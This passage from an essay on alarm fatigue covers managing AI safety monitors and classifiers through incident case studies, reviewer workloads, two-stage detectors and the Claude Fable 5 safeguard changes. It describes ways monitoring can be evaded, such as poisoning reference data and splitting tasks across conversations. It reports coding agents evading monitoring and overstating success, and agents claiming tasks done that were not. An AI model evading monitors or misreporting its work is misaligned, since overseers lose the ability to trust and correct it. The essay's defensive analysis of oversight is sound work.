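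The standards' definition of an alarm is a bigger obstacle than their numbers. The IChemE Safety Centre defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators should have a defined response and enough time to carry it out. A flag with a 1 in 39,600 chance of being right hardly indicates a problem in this sense. By these standards, the AI operator should log the flag or pass it to another automatic check, and involve a person only when further evidence makes danger much more likely.

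### Alarms that staff come to expect

People also ignore alarms that arrive much more slowly. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that control room staff routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. That is two or three every ten minutes, close to the manageable rate in EEMUA 191, so the average rate probably doesn't fully explain why staff ignored them. One incident at the plant produced 8,500 alarms, or 12 a minute, and flooding like that gives staff little reason to trust the system on quieter days.

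The Washington Metro's control centre also received routine alarms, including one type that warned of faults in the equipment that kept trains apart. The Metro detected trains with track circuits, which are electrical sections of track. On 22 June 2009, a train stopped on a faulty circuit near Fort Totten station, and the automatic control system stopped detecting it. The next train ran into the back of it, and nine people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) that, because the control system had lost the stopped train, it kept sending speed commands to the following train until impact.

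The control centre's software raised an alarm when a track circuit failed, but such alarms were very common in normal operation. The NTSB blamed this volume and the software's design in findings reprinted in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*. Nobody could have expected the controllers to realise a collision was coming or warn either driver. This conclusion goes further than alarm fatigue, because it implies that even a fresh, attentive controller would have had little chance of picking out the alarm that mattered.

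These alarms could also be correct many times without consequence. The driver of the stopped train was driving it by hand, well below the permitted speed, so it stopped inside the faulty section. A faster train would probably have rolled through, and the system would have detected it again on the other side. Controllers who saw trains pass safely despite such alarms had some reason to think they could delay responding.

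A test could have found the fault without relying on anyone's attention. After near-collisions at Rosslyn station in 2005, the Metro had a better procedure for checking track circuits, but did not adopt it across the system. The NTSB cited this failure as part of the probable cause, because the procedure would have identified the faulty circuit before the crash. A novelty detector can also fail without obvious signs, so its operator should regularly test it with inputs it ought to flag.

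### A warning switched off at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground about three miles from Guam's airport, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. A ground-based system should have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, so that they could tell the pilots, but it gave no alarm. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) explains that, to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts, staff had restricted the system to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which covers less than 4% of the area within its outer edge.

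The people who agreed to the restriction reportedly meant it to be temporary. They prepared the new settings in March 1993 and put them into use in February 1995. In July 1995, evaluators noted that the facility's warning was inhibited, but the restriction stayed. In April 1996, new software went into operation with the same settings. Investigators found no written record of the original agreement and no trace of the notice to pilots cited in the 1995 evaluation.

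NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) gives the probable cause of the crash as the captain's poor handling of the approach and the crew's failure to check it, and lists the restricted warning as a contributing factor. In a simulation described in the NTSB report, the original settings would have produced a warning about a minute before impact. According to NTSB's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), this would have been enough time for controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to avoid the hill.

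It is less certain that they would have done so. The approach controller was not watching the flight, although the rules required it. The controller also did not notice a different low-altitude warning, which appeared on another display six seconds before impact and stayed there for at least 23 seconds afterwards. But that warning came too late to help, and the restricted system would have made a sound as well as showing a message.

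After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, adjusted the system's settings and restored the warning in just over two weeks. The warning still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. That is a light load by the standards for industrial plants, so better settings might have made the restriction unnecessary years earlier. The FAA then checked all 193 sites with the system and found incorrect settings at another airport. Test flights at 23 sites revealed a previously unknown blind area at a third airport.

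The staff at Guam restricted the warning system to deal with a real nuisance, and the restriction appeared to work. It had no obvious commercial motive, unlike the suppressed braking in Uber's self-driving test car. An AI operator could easily do the same by suppressing all flags in one language. The daily count would fall, and reviewers would be grateful. Such a rule needs a named owner and an end date, so it lapses unless someone renews it. The operator should also test the suppressed area with dangerous examples, as the FAA's test flights did for the warning system.

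Even experienced operators can misjudge which alarms to remove. HPOG describes an organisation that removed or downgraded several alarms on the advice of experienced control-room operators. A later safety assessment found that the plant's layers of protection depended on some of those alarms, and the organisation had to reinstate them.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The best field evidence that a "cry wolf" effect is not inevitable also comes from air traffic control. Conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft are on course to come closer together than the rules allow. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues used radar records of 497 of these alerts from five US facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, and how long the response took.

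Wickens and colleagues found that 47% of the alerts were false. If false alerts had taught controllers to ignore the system, controllers at facilities with more false alerts should have responded more slowly to true alerts, or failed to respond to more of them. The study found neither pattern. Five facilities are too few to rule out a small effect, and they may also have differed in traffic or staffing. Still, the study measured what professionals did at work, which most laboratory research on distrust cannot do.

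Several features of these alerts probably protected the controllers. An alert sounds before a predicted conflict, so there is usually time to check it. The controllers were also watching the same aircraft on radar and often changed a flight's course before the alert sounded, so it served as a second check on traffic they already understood. An unnecessary alert caused them little trouble because they could see at a glance why it had sounded. If they ignored a true one, they had often already dealt with the danger.

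Reviewers of a novelty detector's flags have few of these advantages. They usually see a conversation for the first time when it is flagged. The flags are also far less precise than the conflict alerts, slightly more than half of which were true. People in the laboratory responded to most alarms at that level of precision, or checked them when they could. The field study therefore contradicts the idea that a large number of false alarms always causes neglect, but it gives little reason to think reviewers will heed flags that are right once in 39,600 times.

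Other estimates for air traffic control are worse. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances in the centres that handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in the facilities that handle them near airports. For low-altitude warnings, the type restricted at Guam, the figures were 91% and 61%. These estimates are based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they are unsuitable for detecting alarm fatigue, because a real alert that a fatigued controller ignored could count as a nuisance.

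Precision can fall much further. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false, leaving two true alerts, or about one in 158. Repeating the study by Wickens and colleagues at such a facility would be a much harder test of whether controllers keep responding, but at that rate it would take decades to collect enough true alerts.

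### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its analysts assess alerts about how software and users behave, so their work is the closest established equivalent to reviewing a novelty detector's flags.

Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The figure in the title reflects practitioners' impressions, not a measurement from alarm records. Many of the alarms that practitioners called false positives were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected the behaviour it was designed to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation within that organisation. For instance, an administrator who scans the company's own network can look just like an intruder. A novelty detector produces the same kind of false alarm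 when it flags something new but harmless.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Limin Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that one security centre collected over four years, at between about 24,000 and 134,000 a day. The example novelty detector's 198,005 daily flags are only somewhat above that range. Most of the centre's alerts came from benign triggers or failed attacks. The organisation knew of 11 successful attacks in the same period, or one for roughly every 10 million alerts. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, since one attack can set off many alerts and a failed attempt may be worth knowing about. It also leaves out any successful attack that nobody discovered.

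More recent evidence shows what analysts do with an alert after opening it. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), by Ronal Singh and colleagues, examines 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical details, such as what a command would do, or improving their written reports. They seldom asked the model to decide whether something was malicious. This suggests that analysts spend much of their effort working out what happened, so a flag without an explanation will take longer to judge. The study covered a single security company, and its analysts may have had firm rules about who makes the final decision.

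None of the three studies measured whether analysts miss more real attacks after a long run of false alarms. When an analyst at a security centre can't tell whether a strange login is legitimate, they can often phone the employee and ask. Many AI companies lack this option, and a reviewer who reads a stranger's conversation with a chatbot usually has only the text to go on.

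## Reducing the number of alarms a person must judge

The example service would need 1,415 people to read its 198,005 daily flags. An operator can reduce that workload before anyone opens a flag. The easiest step is to stop the detector from flagging harmless things that reviewers have already seen. The operator can then group similar flags, let software respond where a mistake is easy to undo, and pass the rest to a slower, more accurate detector, so that people read only what remains. Each step can also discard dangerous conversations, and the operator won't notice because nobody reads what was removed.

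### Adding harmless cases to the reference data

Feng and colleagues needed only 20 Swahili examples to stop most of the flags on Swahili conversations. Each week, an operator's reviewers can confirm a sample of flags as harmless, and the developer can add those conversations to the reference data.

Suppose half the harmless novelty in the example belongs to kinds that recur, such as a new language or file format. Once the detector flags these at the 1% rate for familiar conversations, they produce 1,000 flags a day instead of 50,000, and the total falls to 149,005. This is a reduction of only about a quarter, because the routine doesn't reduce the 98,000 flags on familiar conversations or the flags on novelty that appears only once.

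The main risk is that a dangerous conversation enters the reference data. If the team adds 1,000 randomly chosen flags a week, it will handle 52,000 in a year, and at a rate of 1 in 39,600 these will include 1.3 dangerous ones on average. Even if reviewers recognise half of the dangerous ones, there is a 48% chance that at least one enters the reference data during the year. The detector may then treat close variants of it as familiar and not flag them, so reviewers would have no chance to catch the mistake. An attacker could also make a planned attack look familiar to the detector by first sending harmless conversations in the same odd format and waiting for reviewers to approve them.

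Correctly labelled examples can also make the detector worse if it measures Mahalanobis distance from a single average. If the reference examples have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction, and the developer adds harmless examples 20 units away in that direction that make up 2% of the new total, the standard deviation rises to about 3. An input 6 units out in that direction used to be six standard deviations from the average and is now less than two, although nobody has checked anything like it. A developer can avoid this by keeping a separate average for each kind of harmless input and using the distance to the nearest one.

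A confirmation also goes out of date when the developer changes the model, because the new version may not behave well in a conversation that reviewers approved for the old one. The operator should replay a sample of the approved conversations on each new version. After every update to the reference data, it should rerun its known dangerous examples and reset the threshold using harmless cases that are not in the reference data.

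### Grouping similar flags

Many flags are near-copies. Suppose software sorts 100,000 of them into 500 groups of 200, and reviewers read five from each group. They then have 2,500 flags to read, which takes 18 people instead of 715. If a group is entirely harmless or entirely dangerous, five readings are enough to tell. But if one conversation in a group of 200 is dangerous, the reviewers have only a 2.5% chance of opening it.

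Grouping therefore finds outbreaks much better than it finds isolated cases. An outbreak that adds 5,000 flags would hardly change the example's daily total, but if those conversations resemble each other, they would form a large new group that is easy to notice.

Grouping flags can also reveal danger that no single flag shows. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a judge who reads one trace (the record of one agent's run) at a time misses failures visible only across several. For instance, a user might spread a forbidden task over 20 innocent-looking conversations. Grouping by similarity might not bring these together, so the operator should also group flags by account.

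The weak point of grouping alarms is the measure of similarity. If the language of a conversation dominates its activations, a Swahili request for a poison may be grouped with Swahili recipes. Reviewers should read the conversations least like the rest of their group, as well as a few chosen at random.

### Responding automatically when a mistake is easy to undo

Software can act on a flag at once if the action does little harm when the flag is wrong. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the session and resumes it if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. Anthropic uses a milder response, passing the flagged request to a weaker model.

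OpenAI has a stricter rule for suspected breaches of a critical security boundary. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), such an alert pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default matters most when there are too many alarms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that include oversight saturating faster than people can intervene. When oversight saturates, pausing any activity that nobody has cleared leaves agents idle instead of letting dangerous ones carry on.

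Automatic responses move the work to users, who can also tire of it. If each of the example's 198,005 flags paused a conversation for one minute, users would lose about 3,300 hours a day. Someone who holds ten conversations a week would see a pause every five weeks on average and might well take it seriously. The toxicologists in the earlier example would see five a week and would soon learn to click "resume". Asking the user also works only when the danger is likely to come from the AI system, because a user who is trying to build a weapon will resume the conversation.

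Pausing an agent can stop it from sending an email but can't recall one it has already sent. Pausing it halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than letting it finish. The operator has to decide for each type of action whether pausing is harmless.

### Passing flags to a second detector

A second detector can be slow and expensive to run, because it examines only what the first one flags. Suppose it keeps 1% of the false alarms and 80% of the true ones. Without any of the earlier reductions, it passes on 1,984 of the original 198,005 flags, and 4 of those are right. Reviewers then find one dangerous conversation in every 496 flags instead of one in 39,600, and 15 reviewers can read them all. An average reviewer will see a dangerous conversation once every three or four working days instead of once every 283. But the service now misses 6 of its 10 dangerous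 conversations a day, five at the first stage and one at the second.

At the earlier prices of $5 per review and $1 million per miss, using the second stage is slightly worse than reading every flag if reviewers are perfect. Reading every flag would prevent $5 million in losses a day and cost $990,000. Reading only the flags that remain after the second stage would prevent $4 million and cost about $10,000. Leaving aside computing costs, the second stage is better if reviewers recognise fewer than 98% of the dangerous conversations they read. Real reviewers will be well below that, and they will probably do better when 1 in 496 conversations is dangerous than when 1 in 39,600 is, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

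These figures assume that the second detector keeps 1% of the first detector's false alarms. A supplier is more likely to have measured its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and the two rates are equal only if the detectors' errors are unrelated. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of all harmless conversations would flag about 100,000 a day if it checked everything. With unrelated errors, 1,980 of those would be among the first detector's false alarms. If both detectors err on the same inputs, far more would be:

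| Share of first-stage false alarms kept | Alarms for people | Share that are right | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,984 | 1 in 496 | 15 |
| 5% | 9,904 | 1 in 2,476 | 71 |
| 10% | 19,804 | 1 in 4,951 | 142 |
| 50% | 99,004 | 1 in 24,751 | 708 |

Dangerous conversations that both detectors miss do less harm in this arrangement. If the second detector would miss only dangerous conversations that the first has already missed, the second stage adds no further misses.

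A second novelty detector is the choice most likely to produce the result in the bottom row, because a harmless conversation in a new language is new to both detectors. A safety classifier makes different errors. The one that Feng and colleagues trained would dismiss the Swahili flags, but it would also dismiss nearly every correct flag on insecure code and false reports about tools. The 80% in the example is plausible for dangers the second detector was trained to recognise, but the figure could be close to zero for unforeseen ones.

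Sending more cases to the expensive detector doesn't always help either. Kramár and colleagues paired a cheap probe with a language model and passed on only the queries about which the probe was uncertain, meaning those that scored within a certain distance of its threshold. As they widened this band, costs rose and errors fell, but beyond some point errors began to rise again. The language model was evidently worse than the probe on some of the queries that the probe found easy. (The error bars were wide, so the best width is uncertain.)

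### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on a two-stage system at a large AI company. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes safety classifiers that stop people from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first published version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

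In the new system, a linear probe reads the activations of the model that is answering the user. It computes a weighted sum of them at every token and averages over recent tokens, so a single odd word can't trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic ran the system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

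| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The second stage mostly saved compute. A single classifier had already cut refusals to 0.038%, and the final system refuses slightly more often. If checking an exchange with the second-stage model takes 1 unit of compute, the earlier two-stage system used about a third of a unit on every exchange and another unit on the 10% it escalated, for an average of 0.43. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that. A probe needs almost no extra compute because the model computes the activations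 anyway, so the new system uses about 0.055 units per exchange, about an eighth as much.

The evidence on recall, in the last column, comes from paid attackers who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. None of them found a trick that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. The ranking of the systems is less certain, because one weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the oldest system's rate of 19.

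Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the stages make the same errors. On attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and the small classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers built from language models, and averaging the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. This is good evidence that the two miss different attacks, but it doesn't show that they raise false alarms on different harmless requests, which determines how much a second stage reduces the load. The probe did flag harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did.

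At the same rates, the example's 10 million conversations a day would produce 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. The second stage would keep about one escalation in 110, close to the 1% in the invented case. Anthropic's system refuses automatically, so it needs no reviewers, but its refusals still include false alarms.

### Why few alarms can mean low recall

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each agent's actions and written reasoning and sent the more serious cases to people. The monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task) over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them set off by staff deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level.

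This is an excellent result for the people who read the alerts, because one person could handle about seven a day without skimming. But the number of correct alerts equals the number of dangerous cases multiplied by recall, so a low count can come from safe agents or from a monitor that misses most dangerous cases. If there were no highest-level alerts in five months, the rule of three allows a true rate of up to three in that period. At that upper limit, there could have been six such incidents if recall is 50%, or 60 if it is 5%. If the monitor can't recognise the behaviour at all, the count sets no limit on the number of incidents.

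Other measurements suggest that results depend heavily on what a monitor looks for. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in another 2% or so. At those rates, ten million trajectories would contain about 200,000 cases of each. OpenAI's and Zhang's figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different agents and surely use different thresholds for severity. But a reader who saw only the 1,000 alerts could easily conclude that such behaviour is very rare.

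A count also leaves out activity that nobody monitored. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its monitoring had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks testing the system as it was that July and found several previously unknown weaknesses (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside a company check whether its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating outside human control, and can themselves be trusted.

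OpenAI has since added more stages, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any person responds: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. In August, the company put the overhead of its multistage monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. That is a considerable expense, but small compared with the salaries of the people who would otherwise have to read the same records.

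### AI models as reviewers

If the operator starts an AI reviewer afresh for each case, it can judge the thousandth case of the day the same way it judged the first. That removes one cause of alarm fatigue, but AI reviewers still miss problems and raise false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that for most models used as monitors, fewer misses came with more false alarms, as happens when any detector's threshold moves, and that open-weight models missed more.

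An AI reviewer's threshold can also move without anyone changing it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each request had several criteria, such as price and service, and each recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one. The models could always see the reviews that exposed the error. The researchers varied only the trace, which here means an account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its answer. The versions ranged from no trace to a step-by-step report in which the assistant claimed to have verified everything.

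The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail in the confident traces, but they wrongly rejected more of the correct recommendations as the traces grew longer. False alarms rose from 39% to 60%. The increase was steepest for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Many of the false alarms came from the way the researchers displayed the evidence. In about 60% of all false alarms, the model's stated reason was uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated that reason and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate on the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. An operator couldn't filter out the remaining false alarms by discarding the less confident ones, because Qwen's average reported confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when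 it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

The experiment used only 19 tasks, with errors in plain view, so its percentages are weak evidence about other reviewers. But it suggests a problem with AI agents, which produce long accounts of their own work. An AI reviewer that kept 60% of the example's false alarms would leave 118,805 flags, enough for 849 people. According to Chen, Zheng and colleagues, when half the work is flawed, the extra false alarms are worth accepting only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. When one flag in 39,600 is right, a miss would have to be about 594,000 times as bad, but in the example it is only 200,000 times as bad.

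A confident account can also mislead a reviewer who has no better evidence, so that an error goes unnoticed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied AI agents that tell a customer a task is done when it isn't, for example by announcing a refund that isn't in the company's database. Advani compared AI judges with a simple program that scores a conversation by the words and word pairs in it. When each flagged 10% of cases, the program found 72% of the false reports and the best judge found 13%. The judges tended to accept confident closing statements as proof that the work was done, and giving them the full task specification didn't help.

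The program's results and the judge's are not directly comparable because the judge's test set had a much higher base rate of false reports. The base rate equals the flag rate multiplied by precision and divided by recall. The program's precision was 50%, which implies a base rate of 7%, and the judge's was 58%, which implies about 45%. At that higher base rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of cases could have found only 22% of the false reports. On the program's test set, the same judge at the same threshold would flag about 8% of cases and still find 13% of the false reports, but its precision would drop to around 11%. The program therefore performs much better than the judge, whose higher precision is an effect of the base rate.

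The program learned from labelled examples of false reports, so it doesn't help with failures that nobody has foreseen. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC was about 0.69, compared with about 0.83 on new tasks in familiar fields. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each type from the new field recovered most of the loss. All the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

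The program's and the judge's scores correlated at only 0.41, so each caught some cases that the other missed. Combining them raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855, a small gain given that the judge took about 3,300 times as long per case. A better second stage would use different evidence, such as a database query, which would settle whether the refund exists no matter how confidently the agent had announced it.

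### Planting known dangerous cases

An operator can measure the recall of the people and machines in the chain by slipping in cases it knows are dangerous. At airports, for example, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts.

Suppose the operator adds 40 planted cases a day to the 1,984 alarms left after the second stage. The 15 reviewers can still read them all. Over a five-day week, the team judges 200 planted cases, and if it recognises 80% of them, the estimate of its recognition rate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. Each reviewer sees only about 13 planted cases a week, so estimating one reviewer's rate as accurately takes a few months. The operator can also tell reviewers immediately when they miss a planted case, which gives them feedback that their ordinary work lacks.

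Planted cases also make dangerous conversations less rare in the review queue. With 40 planted a day, 44 of 2,024 alarms are dangerous, or 1 in 46, and each reviewer sees about three of them a day. If the experiments on visual search are a guide, reviewers should then miss fewer real cases too. Planting cases is practical only after the other steps have shortened the queue. To reach 1 in 46 among all 198,005 flags, the operator would have to plant about 4,400 cases a day.

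Test cases measure only the stages they pass through. If the operator adds 100 to the ordinary traffic, the example's detector will flag 50, the second stage will keep 40, and reviewers who recognise 80% of those will catch 32. A test of the reviewers alone would give 80% and leave out the 60 cases lost in the earlier stages. OpenAI tested its monitor for long-running agents from the start of the chain, by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. A replay can't be exact, because the model may act differently the second time.

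Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. If these all come from an old collection, or involve accounts with no history, reviewers will flag them because they look like tests, and the measured recall will be too high. The operator needs a steady supply of new cases that look like the current week's traffic. It must also keep planted cases out of its statistics and stop them from triggering real consequences, such as a suspended account.

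The hardest problem is that people can only plant dangers they have thought of. The operator can approximate unforeseen dangers by planting kinds of failure that the developers left out of the training data for every stage and that nobody has described to the reviewers. To look for dangers nobody has thought of, the operator has to keep reading a random sample of the conversations that no detector flagged.

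## Commercial pressure to loosen a detector

Reading conversations that no detector flagged costs money and almost never turns anything up, so it is an easy item to cut from a budget. A company also has reasons to raise the detector's threshold. The argument that it will tend to do so has three premises:

1. False alarms are frequent and easy to see, and the company and its customers pay for them.
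2. Misses are rare, come to light late or not at all, and often harm someone else.
3. The company adjusts the threshold in response to the complaints and costs that reach it.

If all three are true, the threshold will drift upwards without anyone deciding to accept more danger.

The example service shows how one-sided the feedback can be. Suppose it blocks every flagged conversation automatically, one wrongly blocked user in 1,000 complains, and one miss in 100 ever comes to light. The company then gets about 198 complaints a day and learns of a miss every 20 days, which is nearly 4,000 complaints for each known miss. If a wrong block costs the user $5 and a miss costs $1 million, 20 days of false alarms cost $19.8 million and 20 days of misses cost $100 million. The company hears about the smaller loss 3,960 times and about the larger one once. (These totals don't prove that the threshold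 is too high. Under the cost rule for thresholds, that depends on how much recall a lower one would gain.)

### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented recent case, although its detectors were safety classifiers, not novelty detectors. When the classifiers flagged a request, mainly in cybersecurity or biology, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

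At launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic expected fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to reduce the number of harmless requests affected. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

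Users soon complained. SecurityBrief quotes a security practitioner whose team saw legitimate prompts trigger fallbacks far more often than the 5% figure had led them to expect. Ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly listed software flaw, were often enough to trigger one. The 5% was the share of all sessions with any fallback, whether correct or mistaken, but the practitioner took it for a false-alarm rate. A team that works only on security could see fallbacks in most of its sessions even if the 5% figure was accurate.

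Fable 5 also launched with hidden restrictions on its use for developing advanced language models. These led to accusations of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised on 11 June and made the restrictions visible. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company said it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Users can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, and keeping those safeguards robust would mean more false alarms for a while, according to the copy of the statement in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic also promised in the statement to make its biology and cybersecurity classifiers trigger less often on harmless requests.

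The US government applied pressure in the opposite direction on 12 June, when it imposed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The redeployed version had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

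C, C++ and Rust programmers seem to have suffered most from the cybersecurity safeguards. *False Positives*, an article on the technology site it-daily, lists "unsafe" and "hook" among the words that could set off a fallback. "Unsafe" is a Rust keyword, so it appears in plenty of ordinary code.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Questions about symptoms or lab results would now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model. Anthropic called the change an improvement, while Constantin (2026) described it as a loosening in the headline *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In the announcement, Anthropic gave no figure for the harmful requests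 that the new classifier missed, stating only that it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions in an average session of the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the new safeguards, along with lower prices, as a response to customer feedback. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, as saying users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the cybersecurity interventions.

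Anthropic kept strong safeguards in both fields when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had recently expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations can use Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. These programmes address some complaints without loosening the safeguards for everyone else, and a looser threshold makes sense for vetted users if dangerous use is rarer among them.

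### Lower benchmark scores

False alarms also lowered Fable 5's scores in independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored the model twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when blocked questions counted as failures. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 38% of the questions, even though answering exam questions poses little danger.

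The effect was much smaller on broader tests. Fable 5's overall score from Vals AI fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, and Fable 5 scored 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%. On the tasks Fable 5 completed without a fallback, it scored 22.8%, still behind GPT-5.5's 23.8%.

A buyer who compares models by these scores sees some of the effects of false alarms but not the harm the classifiers prevented. A company could rise 92 places in one of these rankings by removing its biology classifier, and the ranking would not reflect any harmful requests that got through as a result.

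### How well the premises hold

The first premise holds for Fable 5, but it depends on the design. Users complained about individual fallbacks because Anthropic labelled them. With the hidden restrictions, users objected to the secrecy instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that customers pay for some requests that the biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, but not for those that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage. The company cites low false-alarm rates in biology and a wish to disrupt coordinated attacks.

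Users have no reason to complain about a novelty detector that only logs its flags, so the pressure to loosen it comes from reviewers' wages. The 1,415 reviewers in the example cost about $990,000 a day, and a manager who has to save money can see that figure much more easily than the five dangerous conversations among the flags.

The second premise is weaker. Researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and Anthropic lost 19 days of access to its new model over a miss that had hurt nobody. A single miss can evidently become public quickly and be very expensive for the company. But these researchers reported what they had found, whereas a criminal would keep it quiet. Who gets hurt also matters, because a customer will complain loudly if an AI agent deletes their files, while a stranger robbed with the agent's help may never learn that an AI system was involved.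 The pressure to loosen should therefore be stronger for detectors of misuse than for detectors of accidents that harm paying customers.

Anthropic's conduct only partly fits the third premise. Complaints clearly influenced its decisions, and it asked users to report wrong flags so that it could adjust the classifiers. But it also made the coding safeguards stricter in July, and it had announced at launch that it would later narrow all the safeguards. Commercial pressure also helped make the first version strict, because accepting a very broad classifier let Anthropic sell the model sooner.

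A company that corrects an overly strict detector will make the same series of announcements as one that gives in to complaints. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs to know how the detector's recall changed.

### Three ways to get fewer flags

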